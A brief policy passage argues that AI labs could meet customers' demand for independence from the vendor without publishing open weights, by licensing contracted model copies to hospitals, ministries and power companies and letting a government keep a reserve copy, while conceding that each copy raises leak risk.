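Staged access is awkward for labs that sell independence, because their customers want open weights so that nobody can take the model away. A lab could meet much of that need without a public release by giving hospitals, ministries and power companies their own copies under contract, with rules on storage and use. A government could also hold a copy in reserve. Each copy would make a leak more likely, but a few dozen organisations are much easier to check than everyone who could download a public release.
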